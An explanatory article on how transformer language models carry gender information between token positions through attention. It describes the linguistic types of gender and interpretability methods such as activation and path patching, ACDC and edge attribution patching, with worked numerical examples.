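# How Transformer Language Models Move Gender Information Between Token Positions

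## What is gender information, and how can attention move it?

Transformer language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT and most other text-generating systems, produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Some of those predictions depend on gender. After "Sarah is a really nice person, isn't", a good model of English gives "she" a much higher probability than "he". After "la robe que j'aime est" ("the dress that I like is"), a good model of French gives the feminine adjective "bleue" a higher probability than the masculine "bleu". Sentences like these suit mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations inside a trained network produce its behaviour, because the right answer depends on one fact and the two candidate answers are easy to compare.

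In both prompts, the word that reveals the gender, called the gender cue, comes several words before the target position, where the model must choose a gendered form. The words in between are the same for either gender. Replacing "Sarah" with "Dave" changes the correct pronoun but none of the words from "is" to "isn't". Replacing "la robe" with "le sac" ("the bag") changes "bleue" to "bleu" but leaves "que j'aime est" as it was. The network therefore has to carry the gender from the cue to the target position. "Gender information" means anything in the network's internal numbers at a given position that differs between the masculine and feminine versions of a prompt and can influence a later choice.

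### Grammatical, lexical and stereotypical gender

The two prompts look alike, but a linguist would not put them in the same drawer.

The French one involves grammatical gender, a sorting of nouns into classes with which other words must agree. Corbett, in *Number of Genders*, a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures, makes agreement the whole of the definition. Kanuri, a language of Nigeria, has one word for "boy" and another for "girl" and still has no gender system, because nothing else in the sentence changes with them. French does have one, with two classes, and "robe" belongs to the feminine class although there is nothing female about a dress. The French prompt comes from Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2022), in *Do LSTMs See Gender?*, who point out that gender is inherent to a noun, whereas a speaker picks singular or plural to suit the message. They also draw attention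 to the article. "La" is a cue in its own right, so a model could get "bleue" right without registering anything about "robe". In the plural, "les" goes with both genders and the noun has to do the work alone. (Their own model was an LSTM, an older kind of network that passes a running summary from word to word, so their results are no evidence about attention.)

Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning, as in "mother" or "Mrs.". A word can have it without referring to a particular person. For example, "son" still takes "his" in "Every son loves his parents", a sentence from Cao and Daumé (2019), *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*. English words rarely show lexical gender in their form. *Towards Lexical Gender Inference* (2022) lists suffixes such as "-ess" in "waitress" as the exception. Words like "sister" and "uncle" have no such ending, so a model must have learned the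 gender of each one in training, much as it must have learned that "robe" is feminine.

A third kind comes from social expectation. Cao and Daumé observe that many people who hear "My cousin is a librarian" infer that the cousin is a woman, though neither noun specifies gender. They call this social gender. In *GKnow*, a benchmark of gender-related prompts, Veloso and Schütze (2026) call it stereotypical gender and distinguish it from "factual" gender, their name for the lexical kind. Their prompts include "The sister is nice, isn't" and "The nurse is nice, isn't". A model may well continue both with "she", but only "sister" is female by definition.

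Names don't fit neatly into these categories. "Sarah" is a female name by strong convention, but "female" isn't part of its meaning as it is for "sister". Veloso and Schütze classify names under factual gender but acknowledge that the gender assumed from a name can be wrong for a given person.

Whether English has grammatical gender depends on what counts as agreement. Cao and Daumé follow the usual view that it has none, while noting that some linguists contest this. Corbett counts the match between a pronoun and its antecedent ("the girl ... she") as agreement, so for him English has a gender system in its pronouns alone, a type he describes as rare. On either view, English adjectives, articles and verbs do not change to match a noun's gender. Researchers who study English models still sometimes use grammatical terms. Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024), in *How Language Models Prioritize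 Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, call their task "gender agreement", and their cues are people's names, nouns such as "actress" and pronouns such as "she". That usage is defensible, but it can mislead a reader who wants to know about French. The English "she" depends on what the text has revealed about a person, whereas the French "bleue" depends on the class of a noun, and a model could use quite different mechanisms for the two.

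### What happens at one position and what happens between positions

A tokeniser first splits a model's input into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Small details such as a preceding space can change the split. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one. A tokeniser can also separate a gendered ending from its word. If it splits "bleue" into "bleu" and "e", the model chooses the gender one token later, when it predicts whether "e" follows "bleu".

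Every token position has its own vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector learned for that token in training, and each layer adds its output to this vector. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream. Because layers only add, whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless something else in the model cancels it. If an early layer adds a feminine component to the vector at "Sarah", a layer near the top can still read it there.

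Each layer has attention heads, which read vectors at earlier positions and write to the current one, followed by a feed-forward network, or MLP (for "multilayer perceptron"). GPT-2 small, a widely studied model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The MLP multiplies the current vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the first matrix as a set of pattern detectors and the second as a set of vectors, one for each detector to add when its pattern appears. A detector that responds to a range of women's names could add the same feminine vector for all of them. Later components could then use the information that a token such as "Sarah" is feminine without a separate rule for every name.

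After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called its logit. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities. For gender, the most convenient measure is the logit difference, the score of one gendered form minus the score of the other, because it leaves out all the other words that might have come next. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used the same measure for a task in which GPT-2 small chooses between two names. The logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the correct name higher 99.3% of the time, although it gave that name an average probability of only 49%. The rest of the probability went mostly to words other than the two names.

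Of all these parts, only attention moves information from one position to another. The MLP acts on each token position independently, as *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) notes for the recent models it covers, and so does the unembedding. If every attention head were removed from a model, its prediction after a token could depend only on that token and perhaps on its place in the sequence. Both English prompts end in the same token, the end of "isn't", and both French ones end in "est". The model would therefore compute the same logits whether the English prompt contained "Sarah" or "Dave", and whether the French one contained "robe" or "sac". Any difference between the two versions at the target position must therefore have passed through at least one attention head, though MLPs may have prepared it at the cue or reworked it along the way or at the end.

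In decoders such as GPT-2 and today's chat models, attention moves information only from earlier positions to later ones, because a mask blocks attention to later tokens. The position of "robe" can therefore receive the gender of "la", but the position of "la" never receives anything from "robe". BERT, the older model that Amirzadeh and colleagues compare with GPT-2, is an encoder, which fills in a hidden word using the text on both sides. According to *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, certain layers in some recent models use local attention, which reaches back only a fixed number of tokens. Information from a more distant cue has to move through a layer without that limit or be relayed through positions in between.

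### Where a head attends and what it carries

For each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and to every earlier one, with the weights adding up to 1. It then writes a weighted sum of what it reads. In the notation of Ferrando and colleagues, where each residual-stream vector $x$ is a row, the head's output at position $i$ is

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

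Here $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The value matrix $W_V$ compresses the vector at $j$ to a short one, often of 64 or 128 numbers, and the output matrix $W_O$ expands the result to full width again. The product $W_V W_O$ is the OV matrix. (Elhage and colleagues write vectors as columns, so the same product appears in their work as $W_O W_V$.) The weights come from two other matrices, the query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$:

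$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The model computes a query from the current position and a key from each candidate position. The better a key matches the query, the larger that position's weight. The model divides the match scores by the square root of the key length $d_k$ to keep them from getting too large.

The query and key matrices enter the first formula only through $A_{ij}$, and the value and output matrices do not appear in the second. The query and key matrices (QK) therefore determine where a head attends, while the value and output matrices (OV) determine what it transmits. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, adopts this distinction from Elhage and colleagues, who illustrate the independence of the two by imagining running a model twice, first only to record the attention weights and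 then with those weights held fixed. In an attention-only model without normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

A plot of attention weights shows only the QK half of a head, so it can't establish whether the head moves gender information. A head may put nearly all its weight on "Sarah" while its value matrix discards whatever marks the name as feminine. Conversely, a head with a modest weight on "Sarah" can matter a good deal if its OV matrix amplifies gender.

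The current position affects what the head takes from a given source only through the attention weight. The head carries the same vector from "robe" to "est" as it would to any other position that gave "robe" the same weight. So the head cannot determine whether the feminine appears as "bleue", "elle" or some other form, and later components have to do that. Elhage and colleagues found side effects of this in one-layer models. A single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

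Newer architectures keep the split, with some complications. Many current models encode word order by rotating queries and keys, which makes attention depend on how far apart two tokens are. *RoVE* (2026) points out that the OV matrix still applies the same map at every distance, and proposes a variant that also rotates the values, so that what a head carries would change with distance. In grouped-query attention, several heads share keys and values but form their own queries. Heads in such a group extract the same information from "robe", but they can differ in how much weight they give it and where their output matrices put it.

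### A worked example of copying

Suppose that one direction in the residual stream stands for gender, with feminine positive and masculine negative. This is an invented model, chosen for easy arithmetic. At "robe" the vector has a coordinate of +2 on that direction. A head active at "est" gives "robe" an attention weight of 0.6 and spreads the remaining 0.4 over positions with no gender component. Its OV matrix maps the gender direction onto itself, scaled by 0.8. The head then adds

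$$0.6 \times 0.8 \times 2 = +0.96$$

to the gender coordinate at "est". Nothing has left "robe", whose own coordinate is still +2, which is why "copying" describes the operation better than "moving".

The +0.96 affects the prediction only if a later part of the model uses it, and the simplest part that can do so is the unembedding matrix. If each unit along the gender direction raises the logit of "bleue" by 1 and lowers that of "bleu" by 0.5, the head raises the logit of "bleue" by 0.96 and lowers that of "bleu" by 0.48, a difference of 1.44 in favour of "bleue". Softmax exponentiates the logits, so a difference between two logits becomes a ratio of probabilities. If nothing else separates the two words, "bleue" is about 4.2 times as probable as "bleu" ($e^{1.44} \approx 4.2$).

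With "sac" at −2 and the same attention weight, every sign flips. The head writes −0.96, the logit difference is −1.44, and the gap between the two prompts is 2.88. If the head instead gave "sac" a weight of 0.3, it would write −0.48, the same as with the original weight and an OV matrix half as strong. Because the output is identical in those two cases, anyone who wants to compare masculine with feminine nouns has to examine the attention weights and the values separately.

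Real models rescale the residual stream before each layer and before the unembedding, so the 1.44 would be multiplied by a factor that depends on the rest of the vector. An OV matrix can also read gender from one direction and write it to another, in which case only components tuned to the new direction will respond. Representing three genders, as in German, would ordinarily take more than one signed number.

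Heads of roughly this type seem to exist. Elhage and colleagues mention in passing, without giving measurements, that in models slightly larger than the ones they analysed, they often saw heads that "copy" a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. Since these heads copy a mixture, heads that carry only gender may be rare.

### When one head reads what another wrote

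The invented head moved the gender information in one step. A later head can also use what an earlier head wrote. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing this, depending on which of the later head's matrices reads the earlier head's output.

In value composition, an earlier component writes something at a position, and a later head that attends there reads it through its value matrix and moves it to another position. In the English prompt, one head could copy the feminine component from "Sarah" to "is", and a later one could copy it from "is" to the end of "isn't". Researchers have traced a route through "is" in GPT-2 small. With the earlier numbers, the first head writes +0.96 at "is". If the second gives "is" a weight of 0.5 and scales gender by 1.25, it adds $0.96 \times 0.5 \times 1.25 = +0.60$ at the target. The pair behaves like a single head whose attention weight is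 the product of the two weights, 0.30, and whose OV matrix is the product of the two OV matrices. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, so many such routes are possible.

Key composition changes where the later head attends. An earlier head writes information at "robe", such as a mark that this noun is the subject of the sentence, and the later head's key matrix reads it, so "robe" gets more attention weight than another noun nearby. In query composition, the earlier head writes at the position from which the later head attends. Wang and colleagues found a clear case in their name-choosing task, where one group of heads writes into the queries of another, steering it away from the wrong name. In both cases, the information passed between the heads may have nothing to do with gender,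 but without it the later head might move the wrong noun's gender to the target.

Early evidence did not suggest that models rely much on this relay. When Elhage and colleagues removed the contribution of value composition from a two-layer model, performance barely suffered. The model relied instead on key composition, which it used to continue sequences that had already occurred in the text. They guessed that virtual heads would matter more in larger models, partly because an ordinary head, with 64 or more dimensions, is unwieldy for small pieces of information. Their example was whether a text is in the first or third person, and gender is a similarly small piece of information.

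Researchers can get a first hint of which heads could work together from the model's weights. Ferrando and colleagues describe a score that multiplies the OV matrices of two heads and compares the size of the product with the sizes of the factors. A high score means that the second head reads much of what the first one writes. But the score doesn't depend on any particular sentence. Two heads may score highly and never attend to the right words, or they may pass on number and tense while gender takes another path. To see how the model handles "Sarah is a really nice person, isn't", researchers have to run it on that sentence and intervene in its computation.

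## How can researchers tell which route the information takes?

A head's attention weights are the easiest thing to inspect, but they don't show what the head copies from the word it attends to. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on a task in which the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Three heads in the later layers attend to "Mary" and raise the logit of her name, while two others also attend to "Mary" but lower it. The attention weights alone would not distinguish the two groups.

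To test whether a head copies names, the researchers took the vector at a name's position after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix and by the unembedding matrix, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for the three helpful heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two harmful heads scored 98% when the researchers reversed the sign of their OV matrices, which means that these heads write the negative of the name they attend to.

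Other heads in the same model attend to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. They carry the name "John" to the end of the sentence, as one would guess, but they also carry the position of the first "John", which earlier heads had written at the second one. The position mattered more than twice as much as the name.

Attention weights can be useful. For the three helpful heads, the weight on a name correlated strongly (above 0.81) with how much the head's output favoured that name. But researchers need other evidence to identify heads of this kind, and most of it comes from changing something inside the network and observing the effect on the prediction.

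### Replacing one activation at a time

An activation is any set of numbers that the network computes on the way to its output, such as what one head writes at one position. Activation patching replaces an activation with its counterpart from a run on a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure. For the English pronoun it would go like this:

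1. Choose two prompts that differ only in the gender cue, one with "Sarah" (the clean prompt) and one with "Dave" (the corrupted prompt, though nothing is wrong with it).
2. Run the model on the "Dave" prompt and store its activations.
3. Run the model on the "Sarah" prompt, overwrite one activation with the stored one, and let the network compute everything after it as usual.
4. Compare the logit difference, "she" minus "he", with that of the unpatched "Sarah" run.
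5. Repeat for the next activation.

Inserting activations from the corrupted run into the clean run is called noising, and it shows which activations the model needs to keep predicting "she". In denoising, the researcher instead runs the model on "Dave", inserts one activation from the "Sarah" run, and checks whether that is enough to restore the prediction "she".

Suppose the logit difference is +3 for "Sarah" and −3 for "Dave". If a denoising patch raises it from −3 to −1, the patch has closed 2 of the 6 points between the two runs. Researchers often report this as a fraction:

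$$\text{recovered} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{-1-(-3)}{3-(-3)} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why noising and denoising can give different answers. If a later component needs signals from both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Restoring only one of them in a corrupted run has no effect, so denoising finds neither. If either signal is enough by itself, noising finds neither and denoising finds both. The French prompt "la robe que j'aime est" could easily be an example of this second case, since both "la" and "robe" indicate the feminine. A researcher who corrupts only the signal from "robe" may see no effect even if the model uses it, because "la" still supplies the gender.

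A successful denoising patch also provides little evidence of how the information reached the patched activation. A late-layer activation from the "Sarah" run already reflects the earlier layers' processing of "Sarah", so inserting it can restore "she" completely without showing which route the information took. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend starting with large pieces, such as the entire residual stream at one position and layer, then moving to single heads and then to the connections between them.

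Researchers trust the logit difference more than other measures, mainly because components add to it roughly linearly. Probabilities are less consistent, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. However, a patch that only disrupts the computation can also change the logit difference. In the "Dave" run, the model firmly prefers "he", so such a patch will pull the logit difference from −3 towards 0. By the formula above, reaching 0 counts as a 50% recovery, although the model has regained no information about Sarah. Researchers can usually detect this by checking the logits of "she" and "he" separately.

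### The other prompt matters

Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. With "Sarah" and "Dave", both prompts have a name in the same place and both call for a pronoun. Components that detect names or predict that a pronoun comes next behave similarly in the two runs, so patching them changes little. This helps researchers isolate the components that carry gender.

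A neutral prompt is a different experiment. When Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied gendered pronouns, their corrupted prompts resembled "That person is a really great friend, isn't". Replacing "Sarah" with "that person" removes the gender, but it also removes the name. A component that matters only because it recognises names could then appear in the results alongside the ones that carry gender. (The choice between a swapped and a neutral prompt also affects any comparison of masculine with feminine.)

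The two prompts should also have the same number of tokens; otherwise the researcher has to decide which positions correspond. Wang and colleagues used only names, places and objects that were one token long. An older technique avoids the second prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the first. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against it because the result depends heavily on the amount of noise, and with slightly too little, the model still gives the right answer.

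### From components to paths

Activation patching measures the total effect of a change, so it doesn't by itself show which route the information took. If patching one head changes the pronoun the model predicts, that head may have added gender information directly to the prediction, or a later head may have read its output and passed the information on.

Suppose a head S, the sender, writes a gender signal at the target position. The signal is +1 when the cue is feminine (the clean prompt) and −1 when it is masculine (the corrupted prompt). S adds this signal directly to the logit difference. The receiver, a head R in a later layer, reads the signal and adds twice its value. The logit difference is therefore 1 + 2 = 3 for the clean prompt and −1 − 2 = −3 for the corrupted one.

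| What comes from the corrupted run | Direct part | Part through R | Logit difference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +1 | +2 | +3 | 0 |
| The whole output of S | −1 | −2 | −3 | 6 |
| Only the path from S through R | +1 | −2 | −1 | 4 |
| Only the direct path from S | −1 | +2 | +1 | 2 |

Ordinary patching gives the 6. It would also give 6 if S added nothing directly and R added three times its signal. Only the last two rows distinguish these cases, and producing them requires S to have its corrupted value for one reader and its clean value for all others. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to do this. Their procedure runs the model four times:

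1. Run it on the corrupted prompt and store the activations.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and store the activations.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again with the sender's output from the first run. Hold every other attention head at its output from the second run, and record what now arrives at the receiver.
4. Run it on the clean prompt once more with the sender untouched. Give the receiver the input recorded in the third run, let everything after it respond, and measure the logit difference.

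In the third run of the example, the researcher records R's new input, −1. In the fourth run, S still adds its own +1 and R adds −2, so the logit difference is −1, as in the table. To measure the direct path instead, the researcher uses the final state of the residual stream as the receiver.

Wang and colleagues froze the attention heads in the third run but let the MLPs recompute, so "direct" means "through no other attention head". If an MLP between S and R rewrites the gender signal, the MLP's contribution counts as part of the path from S to R.

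Freezing the heads also keeps them from compensating for a change elsewhere in the model. In cruder interventions, this compensation can hide a head's effect. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three of the helpful heads in the name-choosing task at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which they called backup heads, compensated. Path patching straight to the output had shown large effects for the same three heads, since frozen heads cannot compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite another study in which compensation made up about 70% of the loss. At that rate, a head whose true effect is 6 would seem to have an effect of 1.8. When the receiver is another head, freezing gives only partial protection, because the layers after the receiver are not frozen in the fourth run.

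### What reaches the receiver's values

Researchers can use path patching to change the input to a receiving head's queries, keys or values while leaving the other two inputs unchanged. This lets them distinguish gender information that the head carries from information that only changes where the head attends.

Suppose R attends to its own position, where S has written, with a weight of 0.5, and its OV matrix multiplies the gender signal by 4. R then adds $0.5 \times 4 \times 1 = +2$, as before. If researchers send the corrupted signal only into R's value input, R adds $0.5 \times 4 \times (-1) = -2$ instead, and the logit difference falls by 4. If they send it only into the query or key, nothing changes, provided that R's attention doesn't depend on gender. The entire effect through R then comes from its value input.

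Suppose that the masculine signal also reduces the attention weight to 0.25, through R's key. Patching only the key gives $0.25 \times 4 \times 1 = +1$, a drop of 1. Patching only the value still gives a drop of 4. Patching both gives $0.25 \times 4 \times (-1) = -1$, a drop of 3. The separate drops add up to 5, but the joint drop is 3, because the attention weight multiplies the value. So a researcher can't simply divide a head's total effect into a "where" share and a "what" share, and the separate patches are worth reporting as well as the joint one.

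Wang and colleagues used the distinction to work backwards through their circuit. Patching the queries of the name-copying heads led them to the four heads that steer those heads away from the wrong name. When they patched the inputs to these four, the values mattered most and the queries had no significant effect. The four heads therefore change where the name-copying heads attend, using information that earlier heads supply through the values. The heads' attention weights would not have shown this difference.

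Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from one sender and its receivers to any set of paths from input to output. They rewrite the network's computation so that every path has its own copy of the input. In the example there are two paths, and the logit difference becomes

$$\text{LD}(x_1, x_2) = S(x_1) + 2S(x_2)$$

If both copies are the clean prompt, the result is +3, as in the ordinary model. With a clean $x_1$ and a corrupted $x_2$, it is $1 - 2 = -1$, the same as when Wang's procedure patches the path through R. A hypothesis is now a list of paths that are supposed to matter. The researcher gives the clean prompt to those paths and the corrupted prompt to all others. If the list is complete, the output should stay the same. This is a demanding test of the claim "gender goes from 'Sarah' to 'is' and from there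 to the end", because every other path receives "Dave" at once. It can also take a lot of compute, because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth.

To score a hypothesis, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues average the absolute difference between the patched output and the original one, and compare it with the difference that results when no path counts as important:

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|\text{original} - \text{patched, listed paths kept}|}{\mathbb{E}\,|\text{original} - \text{patched, no paths kept}|}$$

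The researchers tried this on induction heads, which continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, in a two-layer model without MLPs. In the standard account, the heads' values depend only on the token at the attended position, taken straight from its embedding. That explained 64.1% of the heads' effect through their values, and adding paths from the same token through the first-layer heads raised the figure to 86.2%. Additions to the account raised the figure for queries from 48.7% to 72.6%, but the figure for keys barely changed. With all three parts combined, the standard account explained 28.2%, and the additions raised this to 48.6%. Since these gaps appeared in one of the best-understood mechanisms in the field, in a tiny model, a simple explanation of how a head obtains gender from "Sarah" should get the same sort of check, especially because the value at "Sarah" can include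 whatever earlier layers have written there.

### Patching a value vector, or setting it to zero

Value patching applies the same idea to a token. It replaces the value vector at one position, such as "robe", with the one from another prompt, and leaves the queries and keys of that layer as they were. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, write this operation out for a single head. In the notation used earlier, where $v_c$ is the value vector at the cue $c$ and $v_c^*$ its replacement, the head's output at position $i$ changes by

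$$A_{ic}\,(v_c^* - v_c)\,W_O$$

Value patching keeps the original attention weight $A_{ic}$, so all of the change in the head's output comes from the value. In the worked example of copying, the gender coordinate was +2 at "robe" and −2 at "sac", the attention weight was 0.6 and the OV scale was 0.8. Replacing the value at "robe" with that of "sac" changes what the head writes by $0.6 \times 0.8 \times (-4) = -1.92$, from +0.96 to −0.96. Patching the whole residual stream at "robe" would also have changed the key there, and perhaps the attention weight. Value patching prevents this only in the patched layer, because later layers receive a changed residual stream and may well attend differently.

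When a text has several gender cues, a researcher can find out which word supplies the gender by patching one word's values at a time.

Value zeroing instead sets the value vector at the cue to zero. It keeps the same attention weights and needs no second prompt. Researchers can then measure how much the vector at the target position changes, or how much the logit difference falls. In the example, the head's contribution drops from +0.96 to 0.

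Zeroing removes everything the head would have taken from the word. If a researcher zeroes the values at "Sarah" and the vector at "isn't" changes a lot, the cause may be gender, number or the fact that "Sarah" is a name. Using the values from "Dave" instead changes the gender and keeps most of the rest constant. Zero is also an arbitrary value. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they set activations to zero, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a baseline. They preferred to insert an average over similar sentences, which removes what varies between the sentences and keeps what they have in common.

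Neither technique can detect a gender effect that works through attention in the same layer. If the model uses gender to find the right noun and then copies something else from it, the gender information is in the keys, which neither technique changes.

### Automated search

The computational graph that Conmy and colleagues used for GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, each a connection through which one component can affect another. Testing them by hand would be tedious, so their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), automates the process. It starts with the complete graph and works back from the output. At each component, it takes the incoming edges one by one and replaces what passes along each edge with the activation from the corrupted prompt. It then measures how much this increases the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the output probabilities and those of the full model.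 KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If the divergence grows by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit. On a task where GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier manual work had also found.

Deleting edges one at a time can miss part of a mechanism when two inputs are redundant. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer in which either of two heads was enough to produce the output. ACDC deleted the first head because the model worked without it, then kept the second because the model now needed it, and so returned only half of the mechanism. If "la" and "robe" supply the feminine independently, ACDC could report a route from only one of them, depending on the order of testing. A researcher can guard against this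 by running the search in different orders, or by using prompts in which only one of the two words reveals the gender.

ACDC also tended to miss heads that make the correct answer less likely, and recovered them in the name-choosing task only at very small thresholds. Its results depended heavily on the replacement activations. Using zeros let it perfectly recover the circuits of two toy transformers that it had handled badly with activations from corrupted prompts, but made its results far worse on a task about documenting Python code.

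Each test in ACDC requires another run of the model. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates the effect of every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass, the computation that normally supplies gradients for training. For an edge with activation $e$ and a measure $L$ such as the logit difference, the score is

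$$\Delta_e L = (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\bigg|_{\text{clean}}$$

Each score multiplies the change that patching would make to the activation by the sensitivity of the logit difference to a small change there. In the example with S and R, the signal changes by −2. The sensitivity is 2 along the path through R, which gives a score of −4, and 1 along the direct path, which gives a score of −2. These scores match the results of real patching exactly because the example is linear.

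Real networks aren't linear, so EAP's estimates can be inaccurate. On the Python task, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates correlated only weakly with the results of real patching ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were about twice as large as the true effects. For the outlying edges they examined, the effect levelled off as the activation moved towards its corrupted value, whereas EAP extrapolates from the initial rate of change. Despite this, EAP matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. It only has to rank the edges in roughly the right order, and the hand-found circuits are themselves an imperfect standard. EAP can't use KL divergence as its measure, because KL divergence is at its minimum in the clean run, where its gradient is zero.

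The gradient can also be close to zero for an edge that matters. Suppose the logit difference follows the gender signal $s$ up to 0.5 and then stays flat. At the clean value of +1, a small change in $s$ has no effect, so EAP gives a score of 0. Replacing +1 with −1 would in fact lower the logit difference from 0.5 to −1. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in 2024, reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over a series of inputs between the corrupted prompt and the clean one:

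$$\text{score}(e) = (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\bigg|_{x_{\text{corr}} + \frac{k}{m}(x_{\text{clean}} - x_{\text{corr}})}$$

$x$ stands for the token embeddings of a prompt, and $m$ is the number of steps. In the example, the gradient equals 1 for three quarters of the way from −1 to +1 and 0 for the rest, so its average is 0.75. Multiplying this by the change of −2 gives −1.5, the true effect. The match is exact because $s$ changes evenly with the input. In a real model $s$ may not, so the score is still an estimate. Computing the score also takes $m$ gradient computations instead of one.

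### Circuits that ignore position

ACDC and EAP usually give each edge one score for the whole sentence. The resulting circuit can include the right heads without showing the positions where they act, which makes it hard to test whether gender information moves from "Sarah" to "is" and from "is" to "isn't".

Haklay and colleagues showed that a circuit found by summing edge scores across positions can also contain the wrong heads. If an edge scores +100 at one position and −100 at another, the sum is zero and the edge is left out. An edge with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position, such as the name's position. To measure the effect of cancellation, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the name-choosing task with and without cancellation between positions. The two lists of the top 1% differed in 17.1% of their edges. A similar comparison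 for the second problem, in which small effects add up across positions, gave 17.5%.

Their remedy, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores each edge separately at each position. It also adds edges between positions that run through a head's query, key or value, and it uses the replacement formula given above for the value edges. The route from "Sarah" to "is" through a particular head's values, for example, gets its own score. On the task about years, PEAP found circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as the position-blind circuits did but had orders of magnitude fewer edges.

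Researchers need a way to line up positions across sentences of different lengths. Haklay and colleagues divide each sentence into labelled spans, so that "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject, and add up the scores within each span. For gender prompts, one span could hold the cue, whether it is "Sarah" or "the old waitress". Scores within a span can still cancel, which brings back a little of the original problem. In their earlier pronoun experiment, Conmy and colleagues handled position by hand, giving "Sarah", "is", "person" and the two pieces of "isn't" separate places in the graph and grouping the other words together.

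### Faithfulness and consistency

A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the whole model. To measure this, researchers replace all activations outside the circuit with average or corrupted ones and run the model. Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. Haklay and colleagues call this kind of ratio soft faithfulness and add a stricter measure, hard faithfulness, which is how often the circuit and the model predict the same token.

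A circuit can score high on faithfulness without closely matching the full model. A simpler version of Wang's circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that oppose the right answer, came closer to the full model's logit difference than the complete circuit did. Leaving out opposing heads raises the logit difference, which can make up for missing helpful heads. Averaging can also hide errors. If the full model has a logit difference of 3 on every prompt and the circuit has 5 on half of them and 1 on the rest, their averages are equal even though the circuit is off by 2 on every prompt. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use absolute differences, which would reveal these errors.

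Wang and colleagues therefore set two further requirements. Completeness means that removing the same heads should harm the circuit and the full model in the same way. Minimality means that each head in the circuit should make a difference, at least once certain others are removed. Every head in the circuit met the minimality requirement, though some only narrowly. The circuit did less well on completeness, because it left out some of the ways the model chooses the name. A targeted search found sets of heads whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the full model's logit difference.

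A second search that uses the same method on new prompts of the same design seems to find mostly the same circuit. As a control, Haklay and colleagues applied one scoring method to three subsets of their data, and the lists of the top 1% of edges differed by only 3.9% on average. Changing how the scores were added up produced a difference of 17.1%.

Changing the prompt design is riskier. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, cite earlier findings that circuits found with one sentence template do not always carry over to paraphrases, and that different corrupted prompts for the same task can produce systematically different circuits. Their proposed method finds circuits without corrupted prompts. It computes training gradients for 100 examples of a task, averages each over five paraphrases, and looks for the few directions these gradients share. A head scores highly if its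 value and output matrices contribute heavily to those directions. They tested the method on twelve tasks, including choosing a gendered pronoun, in GPT-2 small and a model of similar size. Its rankings were about as good as those of EAP and EAP-IG. In the name-choosing task, all ten top-ranked heads belonged to Wang's circuit.

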